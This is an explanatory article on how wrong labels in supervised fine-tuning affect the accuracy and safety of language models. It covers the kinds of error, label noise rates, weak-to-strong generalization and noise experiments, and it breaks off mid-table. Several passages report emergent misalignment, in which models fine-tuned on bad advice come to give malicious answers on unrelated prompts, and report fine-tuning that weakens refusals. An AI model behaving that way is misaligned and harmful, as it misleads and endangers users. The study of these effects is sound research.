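# How wrong labels in supervised fine-tuning affect the accuracy and safety of large language models

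## Supervised fine-tuning and the kinds of wrong label

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on prompts, such as questions or instructions, that are each paired with a target answer. This target answer is called the label, and it may be one word or several pages long. Pretraining on a very large body of text has already taught the model to continue almost any passage, and SFT shifts those continuations towards the style and content of the labels. Developers use SFT to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and other organisations use it to adapt an assistant to their own field.

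Almost every supervised fine-tuning dataset contains some wrong labels. Training on them can lower the model's accuracy, though sometimes by surprisingly little. Certain kinds of bad answer also make the model behave harmfully or maliciously on prompts unrelated to the training data, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The outcome depends on both the kind and the amount of error.

### What the training does

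A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $q$ and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. SFT takes the token that does come next in the label and adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable. For a label of $N$ tokens, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_j \mid q,\, y_{<j})$$

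where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_j$ for the $j$-th token of the label and $y_{<j}$ for the tokens before it. This is the token-level cross-entropy. A token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the tokens that the model least expected pull hardest on the weights. Training averages the loss over a small batch of examples, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next batch. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ROBUSTFT*, which proposes a method for fine-tuning on noisy data, write the goal for a whole dataset as minimising the expected value of $-\log p(y \mid q)$, the same sum without the division by length. The prompt's own tokens often stay out of the loss, as they do in the experiments of *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026).

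The loss formula doesn't account for whether a label is true. If a label dates the Eiffel Tower to the 10th century, the loss falls as the model assigns that date a higher probability. A long label can also be wrong in only a few places. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) examines BIRD, a widely used collection of questions paired with database queries in the language SQL. One question is about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its query selects tweets with more than 10. Most of the query is correct SQL, and SFT would teach the model both the correct part and the mistake.

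An epoch is one pass through the dataset, so the model sees every wrong label once per epoch. Luo and colleagues trained for two epochs. Most runs in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise* lasted two or three, though the smallest model trained on its translation data for 30.

Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a $d \times k$ weight matrix $W$ with $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, $A$ is $r \times k$, the rank $r$ is a small number, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise* compares the two methods on GPT-2, an old and small model, with 40% of sentiment labels flipped,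 and reports 75.5% accuracy after full fine-tuning and 73.9% after LoRA. This one result gives no sign that LoRA protects against wrong labels, as it might if training fewer numbers left less room for memorising errors.

### What counts as wrong

A wrong label is easy to define for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. If a negative review is labeled "positive", the label is wrong. Open-ended text is harder to judge because a question can have many acceptable replies, and a reply can fail through a single wrong number, faulty reasoning, or harmful advice. Anyone who counts errors in such data has to choose a standard first. For example, Zhu and Choi count an error when a BIRD question asks for the movies with the most ratings and the query returns only one of several tied titles, but a more lenient auditor might accept that query.

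Wrong labels can differ greatly from one another. Suppose the prompt is "Is it safe to keep driving when the red oil-pressure light comes on?" A correct label would be "No. Stop as soon as you safely can and switch off the engine."

| Kind of error | The faulty label |
|---|---|
| Random flip | "Yes." (the dataset has only yes/no labels, and a coin toss reversed this one) |
| Answer taken from another question | "Every 10,000 kilometres, or once a year." |
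| A weaker model's honest mistake | "Yes. The light is a reminder that an oil change is due, so book one in the next few weeks." |
| Subtly incorrect answer | "Yes, for a short trip. The bearings hold a film of oil, which is enough for about 50 kilometres below 2,500 rpm." |
| Obviously incorrect answer | "Yes. Put tape over the light and drive faster, so that the wind cools the engine." |

Flipped labels and borrowed answers are random errors, because they do not depend on what the prompt is about. Honest mistakes are systematic. A model that mistakes the pressure light for a service reminder will probably do so whenever the subject comes up, and a second model trained on its answers can learn the same mistake. Deliberately bad answers are also systematic, because every one of them misleads the reader.

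Experimenters like random errors because they can produce them at any noise rate, the share of examples with a wrong label. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise* reverses sentiment labels, swaps answers between questions and swaps translations between sentences. In one example, "Swimming at night is dangerous" is paired with a French sentence about the strawberry season, a mistake few human annotators would make. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) comes closer to real errors. It compares a set of random flips with two sets of training labels built from real disagreements between annotators. One uses every dissenting judgement from a single annotator, to simulate a person who missed the training, and the other substitutes dissenting judgements at random, to simulate a lapse in quality control. All three sets have 15% noise, but in the two built from real disagreements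 the errors are concentrated in examples that people find hard. Even with plain flips, accuracy can depend on which examples are mislabelled. In the GPT-2 test at 40% noise, accuracy was 82.3% when the experimenters chose the examples at random and 75.5% when they chose them for their influence on the model.

Subtly and obviously incorrect answers come mostly from safety research. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They then prompted it separately for a correct, a subtly incorrect and an obviously incorrect answer to each question. The obviously incorrect answers are often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor, while the subtly incorrect ones contain more technical detail and are harder to detect.

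### Where wrong labels come from, and how common they are

Human annotators can mislabel examples when they are tired or inattentive, have thin guidelines, or face questions on which people reasonably differ. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) gives these reasons and measures the share of wrong labels in four datasets whose labels record whether one text is factually consistent with another. In samples of 160 examples per dataset, the share ranged from 6.2% in PAWS, a set of paraphrases, to 21.2% in BEGIN, a set of dialogue replies. Experts re-examined only the labels that differed from the answers of a group of language models, so these figures leave out any mistakes that the models and annotators had in common.

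How much such screening can miss is clear from BIRD. Zhu and Choi drew 2,500 training examples at random and put each through two to four rounds of expert checking. They corrected the SQL query in 52.1% of them. Counting faulty questions and faulty background notes as well, 61.1% had at least one error. These are not quibbles over style, because the procedure required each corrected query to return a different result from the original. A language model that screened the same examples was right in 90.6% of its error reports but found only 24.5% of the errors. Figures that rest on machine screening are therefore probably too low. Many of the BIRD errors are also systematic. Annotators repeatedly forgot to remove duplicates when counting, and a model trained on the uncorrected data removed them properly in only 5 of the 30 problems that called for it. (That model learned by reinforcement learning,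 which rewards the model's own attempts, and not by SFT.)

Automatic collection from the web adds other errors, for instance when a program labels examples by a rule that doesn't fit all of them. A growing share of training data comes from other language models, and its quality varies widely. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a well-known set of 1,000 hard questions with step-by-step solutions by a Google model. Only 53.6% of the solutions were correct, according to their own grader. They knowingly kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model they were training to learn the process of reasoning. They had also discarded every question that either of two smaller models could solve, so a high error rate was to be expected.

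Other studies report lower rates. In *X-Coder* (2026), human checkers reviewed 150 programming tasks and found that 12.7% of the model-written reference solutions were wrong. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), 11 of 40 sampled training answers contained a clear factual error, though a single judge model did the checking and the confidence interval runs from 16% to 43%. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes an audit of about 38,000 problems from OpenMathReasoning that removed 0.40% for a wrong or missing answer. The audit was meant to judge whether each problem was suitable for training, not to solve them all, so the true rate could be much higher.

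### How researchers measure the effect

The most common measure is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with an answer key. Researchers instead score extracted answers and translations by their overlap with a reference text (F1 and BLEU, respectively). Answer keys have errors too. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD's small development set and 62.8% of those they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow. After they corrected 100 test examples, one system rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. Such errors are especially hazardous for research on wrong labels, because a model scores higher for copying a mistake that the training data and the test share.

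A second language model, called the judge model, usually scores free-form answers against written criteria. To measure the misalignment rate, researchers ask the model being tested open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and report the share of answers that the judge rates as misaligned. The details differ between studies. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses eight questions and counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and is outside the subject of the training data. Without the last condition, a model trained on risky financial advice would count as broadly misaligned for giving more of that advice when someone asks how to make money quickly.

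Wang and colleagues use 44 questions and a stricter rubric. To count, an answer must show malicious intent to harm or control people, or promote something illegal or unethical; a wish for more power is not enough. The rubric also treats absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obviously incorrect data produce more of them. Two studies that both report a rate of 20% may therefore be describing quite different models.

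Two other safety measures recur. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. *HalluLens* (2025) argues that it tests whether a model has learned human falsehoods rather than whether it makes things up, and notes that some of the benchmark's reference answers are inaccurate. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model can comply with harmful requests without being broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with no refusal training, and it scored 7% on their misalignment measure because of a few narrow areas, with no general malice.

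### Why a study needs two comparisons

Suppose a model fine-tuned on noisy data scores $A_{\text{noisy}}$. One natural comparison is with the untuned baseline, the same model before this fine-tuning, at $A_{\text{untuned}}$. Another is with a clean-data control, the same model fine-tuned on correct answers to the same prompts, at $A_{\text{clean}}$. The three scores fit together as follows:

$$A_{\text{noisy}} - A_{\text{untuned}} = (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{untuned}}) + (A_{\text{noisy}} - A_{\text{clean}})$$

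The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning as such and the second is the effect of the wrong labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise* reports all three scores. On questions about a passage of text, the model Llama-2 7B had an F1 score of 20.0 untuned, 85.7 after clean fine-tuning, and 79.0 after fine-tuning with 20% of the answers swapped. Next to the untuned model, the noisy data brought a gain of 59 points; next to the control, the swaps cost 6.7. Both statements are true, and they answer different questions. Someone deciding whether to train on this dataset at all needs the gain, and someone deciding whether to pay for cleaning it needs the cost. (Part of the gain is probably just the model learning the expected format. On a two-class sentiment task the same untuned model scored 1.1%, where guessing would give about 50%.)

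Many studies compare a model trained on wrong labels only with the untuned model, not with one trained on clean labels. Luo and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B fell from 65.3% to 59.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after training with 30% noise. The wrong labels lowered the score by over ten points if clean training would have raised it to 70%, but by almost nothing if clean training would have lowered it to 60%. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) has the same problem. It mixes correct and incorrect answers in varying shares, but uses the result for untuned GPT-4o as its data point for 100% correct data. The difference between that result and the one for the model trained on 90% correct data combines the effect of the incorrect answers with the effect of fine-tuning.

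Fine-tuning can do considerable harm even when the data is correct. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model already good at school mathematics, on the original worked solutions of GSM8K, a standard set of such problems. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas training on solutions in the model's own words instead raised it to 94.6%. The original solutions differ greatly from the way the model reasons, and learning to imitate them disrupted a method that worked. Training on correct data can also reduce safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened two models' refusal of harmful requests, though less than training on harmful material did. A researcher who trained a model on faulty mathematics and compared it only with the untuned model could easily blame the errors for a loss of safety that correct data can also cause.

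The GSM8K result also limits what can serve as a control. Two sets of solutions to the same problems led to scores more than 11 points apart, so comparing correct answers by people with wrong answers by a model would confuse the effect of error with that of style. The correct and incorrect answers should have the same prompts and, as far as possible, the same author. The datasets of Wang and colleagues meet both conditions, since GPT-4o wrote all the versions. In their tests, models became misaligned after training on the bad advice but not after training on the good advice. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) uses a similar design on a larger scale, with twelve combinations of subject and task, 4,500 examples in each, and a good and a bad answer to every prompt.

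## Why a model averages out some errors and copies others

Fine-tuning on noisy labels works much like a vote. Suppose 1,000 people answer the same four-option question and 600 of them get it wrong. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, each of those gets 200 votes and the correct option still wins with 400, but if all 600 choose the same wrong option, the correct one loses. A real dataset usually has only one label per prompt, so the model has to combine the labels of similar prompts.

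### What the loss function rewards

Take one prompt, and let $q(y)$ be the share of its labels that give the answer $y$ and $p(y)$ the probability that the model assigns to $y$. The average cross-entropy over those labels is

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the labels, so training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the labels' proportions, and is zero only when the two are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces those proportions exactly, including the proportions of wrong answers.

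Now let there be $K$ possible answers and a noise rate $e$, with each error equally likely to land on any of the $K-1$ wrong answers. The best fit is

$$p(\text{correct}) = 1-e, \qquad p(\text{each wrong answer}) = \frac{e}{K-1}$$

The correct answer stays on top as long as $1-e > e/(K-1)$, which rearranges to $e < (K-1)/K$. For a yes/no question ($K=2$) the limit is one half. At 40% noise the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, and at 60% noise these swap. With four options the limit is three quarters, so at 60% noise the correct answer still leads by 0.4 to 0.2. In open-ended text the possible wrong answers are so numerous that answers borrowed at random from other questions almost never coincide, and the limit is close to 1. (A correct answer can also be worded in many ways, which splits its own probability and narrows the lead.)

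This limit applies to the model's top choice. A model that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities will still be wrong at rate $e$, because it has learned to give the wrong answers that total probability. Most systems let the user adjust this with a temperature $\tau$, which makes the chance of an answer proportional to $p(y)^{1/\tau}$. With four options and 40% of labels wrong, the model errs 40% of the time at temperature 1, 13% at 0.5 and less than 1% at 0.25.

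Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a more general version for data from several labellers, assuming unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution. At temperature 1, the model cannot do better on average than the best labeller. At a low enough temperature, it can in some cases, such as when a single labeller makes uniformly random mistakes. They tested this by training transformers on chess games between people rated below a set maximum. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was nearly zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diversity in that data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes that the benefit requires the labellers' errors to be uncorrelated.

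### Errors that agree with one another

If a fraction $e$ of the labels on a question are wrong and they all give the same wrong answer, the best-fitting model assigns that answer probability $e$ and the correct one $1-e$. The correct answer is then the most likely one only if $e$ is below one half, however many options there are.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a model that sorts messages into categories, such as the department that should handle a ticket. Replacing 20% of the training labels with random alternatives lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while replacing them with the option that clean models most often confused with the correct one lowered it by 7.4 points. These are single runs, and Khan and Misri identified the confusable options from the test items, which may exaggerate the difference. A model that learned the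 label probabilities exactly would have lost no accuracy in either case, because 20% is well below the error rate at which a wrong label would become more common than the correct one. But on a twelve-option question, the correct label has a probability of 0.80, while each wrong label has about 0.02 if the errors are scattered and a single wrong label has 0.20 if they agree. A model that estimates these probabilities from a few thousand examples will rank a wrong label first more often when the gap is smaller.

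The same experiment supports the prediction about probabilities. After training with 40% random errors, the model was right on 78% of test items but gave its chosen answers an average probability of only about 54%, close to the 60% that an ideal fit would give. The training program also adjusted the model's confidence using partly corrupted labels, which may have caused part of that drop.

Errors predictable from the prompt are worse still, because the limit applies to each kind of prompt separately. Suppose 5% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, and this 5% includes every label on oil-pressure lights and nothing else, with the same misconception repeated in each. The noise rate for those prompts is 100%, and the best fit is a model that is always wrong about oil pressure and right about everything else. More data of the same sort only raises the probability the model assigns to the wrong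 answer. Lowering the temperature doesn't help either. If 70% of the labels for some kind of prompt share an error, a temperature near zero raises the share of wrong answers from 70% to almost 100%.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared random errors with errors that follow a rule, using small language models trained from scratch on mathematics. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that reproduced these proportions would give the correct solution half of the probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability when the errors were random, but about 49% when one false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem. The models trained on random errors also solved more test problems, 52.8% compared with 35.5%. When solutions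 that followed the false rule made up 60% of the data, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, as one would expect if models copy a consistent error once it makes up more than half of the data.

The 59% figure is higher than the vote alone predicts, and no one has established why. Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that the preference for correct solutions grows with the complexity of the false rule, because it rested on comparing the correct solution with only one of many possible wrong ones. Whether the model could predict the error did matter. In models of 0.4 to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell from about 55% to 44% when a single digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, although the correct solution still outweighed that wrong answer.

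### What changes when training is finite

When each prompt has only one label, a model can reach a lower training loss by memorising every label, right or wrong, than by averaging the labels of similar prompts. Large networks can do this. *ChronoSelect* (2025) recounts early experiments on image classifiers in which ordinary networks memorised an entire dataset of randomly assigned labels. Later work found that networks learn simple patterns first and fit the wrong labels afterwards. The usual explanation is that correct labels on similar examples push the weights in the same direction, so their effects add up, whereas random errors push in different directions and largely cancel. To memorise an error, the network has to adjust its weights for that specific example.

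Pretraining on text appears to delay the memorisation of wrong labels. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) found this in BERT, an early language model used mostly for classification. After learning the task, BERT mostly ignored the wrong labels for a long period before it began to memorise them, whereas a pretrained image network began memorising them at once. BERT's delay was so long that it made little difference exactly when training stopped.

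*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied the process inside small GPT-style models trained from scratch. One model learned four-digit addition from 40,000 sums, 5% of which were labelled with a total that was wrong in every digit. By step 4,000 it gave the correct totals for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had been shown only wrong totals for them. After step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong totals, and by the end of training it reproduced them almost perfectly while still solving new sums.

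The model could still add after memorising the wrong answers. Du and colleagues decoded the answer from each of its four layers. At layer 2, they found the first digit of the correct total for about half of the mislabelled sums, but the wrong digit replaced it near the output. In a second task, where the model had to combine two facts about people, removing the intermediate fact from its internal state also damaged its recall of memorised wrong answers. The model seems to have done the normal calculation first and changed the result to the memorised answer in later layers, which would explain why memorisation did so little harm on new prompts. Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse eventually as the share of wrong labels rises.

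Related evidence comes from fine-tuning pretrained models on reasoning problems. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024) found that models' accuracy on training questions before they memorised the solutions closely matched their accuracy on the test.

However, Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that two-layer networks learning modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones from the start, as did a small classifier of handwritten digits. Their networks processed the whole dataset at every step, and a label that conflicts with the pattern can then change the weights more than one that agrees with it. SFT uses small batches and starts from a pretrained model, so this result may not apply there. These networks also retained the correct rule.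 After training with 80% wrong labels, Liu and Lu recovered nearly perfect test accuracy by keeping only the strongest periodic component of each neuron's weights.

*NoiseBench* (2024) fine-tuned models to find names in text. When the label errors were simulated, the models at first agreed more with the correct labels than with the noisy ones they were training on, as the usual account predicts. With real annotation errors, the models fitted the errors from the beginning. This makes sense if real errors follow patterns, because the model then learns them the same way it learns the task. Stopping training early can protect against random errors, but it probably helps much less with the mistakes people make.

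### Labels from a weaker model

When a weaker model writes the labels, its errors tend to be systematic. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked how many of these errors a more capable model would copy. They wanted to know how people could one day train AI systems that are better than they are at a task, and they used a small model as a stand-in for the human.

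They first fine-tuned the small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels, and another copy of the larger model on correct labels. This last model is a clean-data control, and its accuracy serves as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

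Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student that copies its teacher perfectly and 1 for a student that does as well as if the labels had been correct. In a side experiment on images, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2%, and a model trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher and that model, a PGR of 42%.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, with teachers as weak as GPT-2 and students as strong as GPT-4. Students almost always outperformed their teachers, but by very different amounts.

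| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Often above 50% for the largest students; about 25% when the smallest teacher labelled for the largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers; above 40% in some cases when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

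PGR does not compare the student with the same model before fine-tuning. On chess, fine-tuning on labels from very weak teachers made some students worse than they were before, even though they outperformed their teachers.

The students did copy errors. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible only if they shared some mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had finished a single pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty fitting one another's errors from limited data. They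 also warn that this may make the results too optimistic, because future models will have been trained on a great deal of human writing and may imitate human errors much more easily.

Their most direct evidence that the kind of error matters comes from experiments that varied it while holding the teacher's accuracy constant. The student was a simple classifier that used a language model's internal features to answer science questions. When the teacher used a subset of the same features, the student could reproduce its errors and barely improved on it. When the wrong labels were random flips, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When the labels contained both kinds of error, the student's accuracy was close to the teacher's before the random flips were added, so it had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

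In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's label to every prompt, so the student could copy it without solving the task. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce the copying by letting the student's own opinion count as part of the label. For a two-class question, let $f(x)$ be the probability that the student gives to one of the classes and $f_w(x)$ the probability that the teacher gives to it. The confidence loss is

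$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The threshold moves so that half of the examples in each batch are above it, which prevents the student from drifting towards one answer for everything. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

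The loss is equivalent to training on a blended label. Suppose the teacher gives "true" a probability of 0.3, while the student gives it 0.9, which is above the threshold and is therefore rounded to 1. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target becomes $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student moves only slightly towards the teacher and keeps its answer. This helps if the student is usually right when they disagree, but otherwise it reinforces the student's errors.

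For the smallest teacher and largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students agreed less with their teachers, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. Smaller students did slightly worse with this loss than with ordinary training. The method is also hard to extend beyond questions with a few possible answers, because the threshold depends on knowing roughly how common each answer should be. Dropout, LoRA and a loss designed for noisy labels brought no clear improvement in preliminary tests.

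### Replications and theory since 2023

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's models. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the original result, which showed little benefit for models of about this size. Dropping the labels that most conflicted with the student's internal features, or replacing them with predictions from those features, generally made the results worse.

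Theoretical work has focused on what stops the student from copying all of the teacher's mistakes. In earlier theory, as *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises it, the student improves on its teacher where it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes, and the improvement grows with the disagreement between the two. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's performance that depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration, and recommends against long training on the teacher's labels.

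The effect of wrong labels may also depend on what the student already knows. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) models a student that has learned the relevant concepts in pretraining, so that the weak labels only bring them out. If that is right, noisy labels should do least harm on tasks the student could nearly do before fine-tuning, and the encouraging results on familiar language tasks may not extend to knowledge that is new to it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise argues that how weak labels are used should depend on whether the student knows the answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses the teacher's internal states to predict which of its labels are correct, and trains the student only on those.

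Existing theories attribute the student's gain to its greater capacity, to stronger constraints on its training, or to stopping before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that the gain depends on using an intermediate number of teacher-labelled examples. It points to large experiments on language models in which adding more examples eventually removed the gain, even when the student was far more capable than the teacher. The paper's derivation predicts this result for errors that depend on the prompt. A developer with a weak teacher and an unlimited supply of prompts can therefore make the student worse by using more of them.

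## Accuracy loss as the share of wrong answers grows

With unlimited data, random errors would not reduce accuracy until some wrong answer became as common as the correct one, and accuracy would then collapse. Real training sets are small, and accuracy usually starts to fall well before that point. How early it falls depends on the task, the model, how the errors arose and, to a surprising degree, chance.

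### Wrong labels compared with messy inputs

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* covers nine combinations of model and task, each with a control trained on clean data. The models are GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The training sets contain 10,000 restaurant and business reviews, 10,000 reading-comprehension questions and 20,000 English–French sentence pairs.

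| Task and measure | Model | Untuned | Clean labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| | Qwen2 | 70.0 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 1.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Passage questions (F1) | GPT-2 | 8.1 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2 | 41.0 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 20.0 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
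| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| | Qwen2 | 18.3 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 16.6 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

With 40% wrong labels, the models scored on average 21% lower than with clean labels. In a two-class task, the correct answer stops being the most common label at a limit of 50% noise, and Qwen2's sentiment curve has roughly the shape that theory predicts: it lost about 4 points at 20% noise, 13 at 30% and 37 at 40%. Translation scores barely fell in the two larger models, as expected when wrong labels rarely agree with one another. But wrong labels rarely agree in the passage questions either, and Qwen2 lost 18 points there. The limit therefore doesn't predict how much accuracy a model loses before reaching it.

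The same experiments also put errors into the inputs while leaving the labels unchanged. In one version, about 10% of the words in an affected example had a typing error, and in another, about 15% had a grammatical error, such as "the food were terrible". Across all 54 of these conditions, the largest drop was 2.0 points, and Qwen2 gained 1.6 to 2.7 points on the passage questions every time. This is probably because the training loss excluded the prompt's tokens, so the models were never trained to produce the messy text, and every example still taught a correct answer. A developer with a limited budget for cleaning data should therefore correct the answers before the spelling of the questions.

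The study compared each noisy model with its clean counterpart layer by layer to find where in the network the wrong labels had their effect. It used CKA, an index that is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. Two clean models trained from different random starting points scored at least 0.89, whereas noisy models fell to between 0.11 and 0.42 against clean ones. The early layers stayed similar, while the later layers, which hold more of the information needed for the task, generally changed most. This fits the late overwriting of correct answers that Du and colleagues observed.

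The model's internal processing also changed for inputs on which its answer stayed the same. For Qwen2 on sentiment classification at 40% label noise, the final-layer index was 0.26 for reviews whose predicted sentiment changed and 0.61 for the rest. A model can therefore keep its test score and still differ internally from one trained on clean labels, though nobody has shown that this difference matters in practice.

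### Variation between runs

Llama-2 scored higher with more wrong labels in two cases. Its sentiment accuracy was one point higher at 30% noise than with clean labels, a difference that could be chance on a test of 1,000 reviews. Its score on passage questions fell to 52.2 at 30% noise, then rose to 73.9 at 40%. That 22-point rise is too large to attribute to chance in the test sample, and the additional wrong labels are very unlikely to have caused it.

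*Analyzing the Effect of Noise* repeated the Llama-2 sentiment run at 40% noise with three other random seeds, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the added weights. Accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, compared with 94.0% to 94.5% for the same seeds with clean labels. The wrong labels therefore did no damage in one run but left the model less accurate than a coin toss in another. The paper interprets this as a sign that 40% noise is close to a critical threshold for this model, where small random differences in training determine the outcome.

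The main results come from single runs, so most of the finer comparisons between models are unreliable. Noise hurt the smaller models more on sentiment and translation and the larger ones more on passage questions, but with three models and a spread of almost 70 points between seeds, this pattern could easily be chance. The contrast between noisy labels and noisy inputs is more reliable because it recurs across models and tasks.

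### Approaching and passing the limit

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) tested the theory more cleanly in *REALM*. They fine-tuned Flan-T5, an older family of Google models, on multiple-choice questions. They simulated three annotators, each of whom labelled a different part of the data and picked a wrong option at random when mistaken. Giving the annotators different accuracies produced average noise rates of about 37%, 50% and 63%. The scores below are for the largest model, with 780 million parameters, after ordinary fine-tuning. The scores for noisy labels are averages of five runs.

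| Test | Options | Limit for random errors | Clean labels | 37% wrong | 50% wrong | 63% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 2 | 50% | 77.8 | 75.1 | 52.0 | 26.3 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 3 | 67% | 71.3 | 56.0 | 48.1 | 43.9 |
| ARC (school science) | 4 | 75% | 64.8 | 58.0 | 56.1 | 53.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 75% | 71.6 | 68.8 | 65.7 | 61.4 |
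| RiddleSense (riddles) | 5 | 80% | 67.8 | 61.5 | 57.1 | 50.4 |

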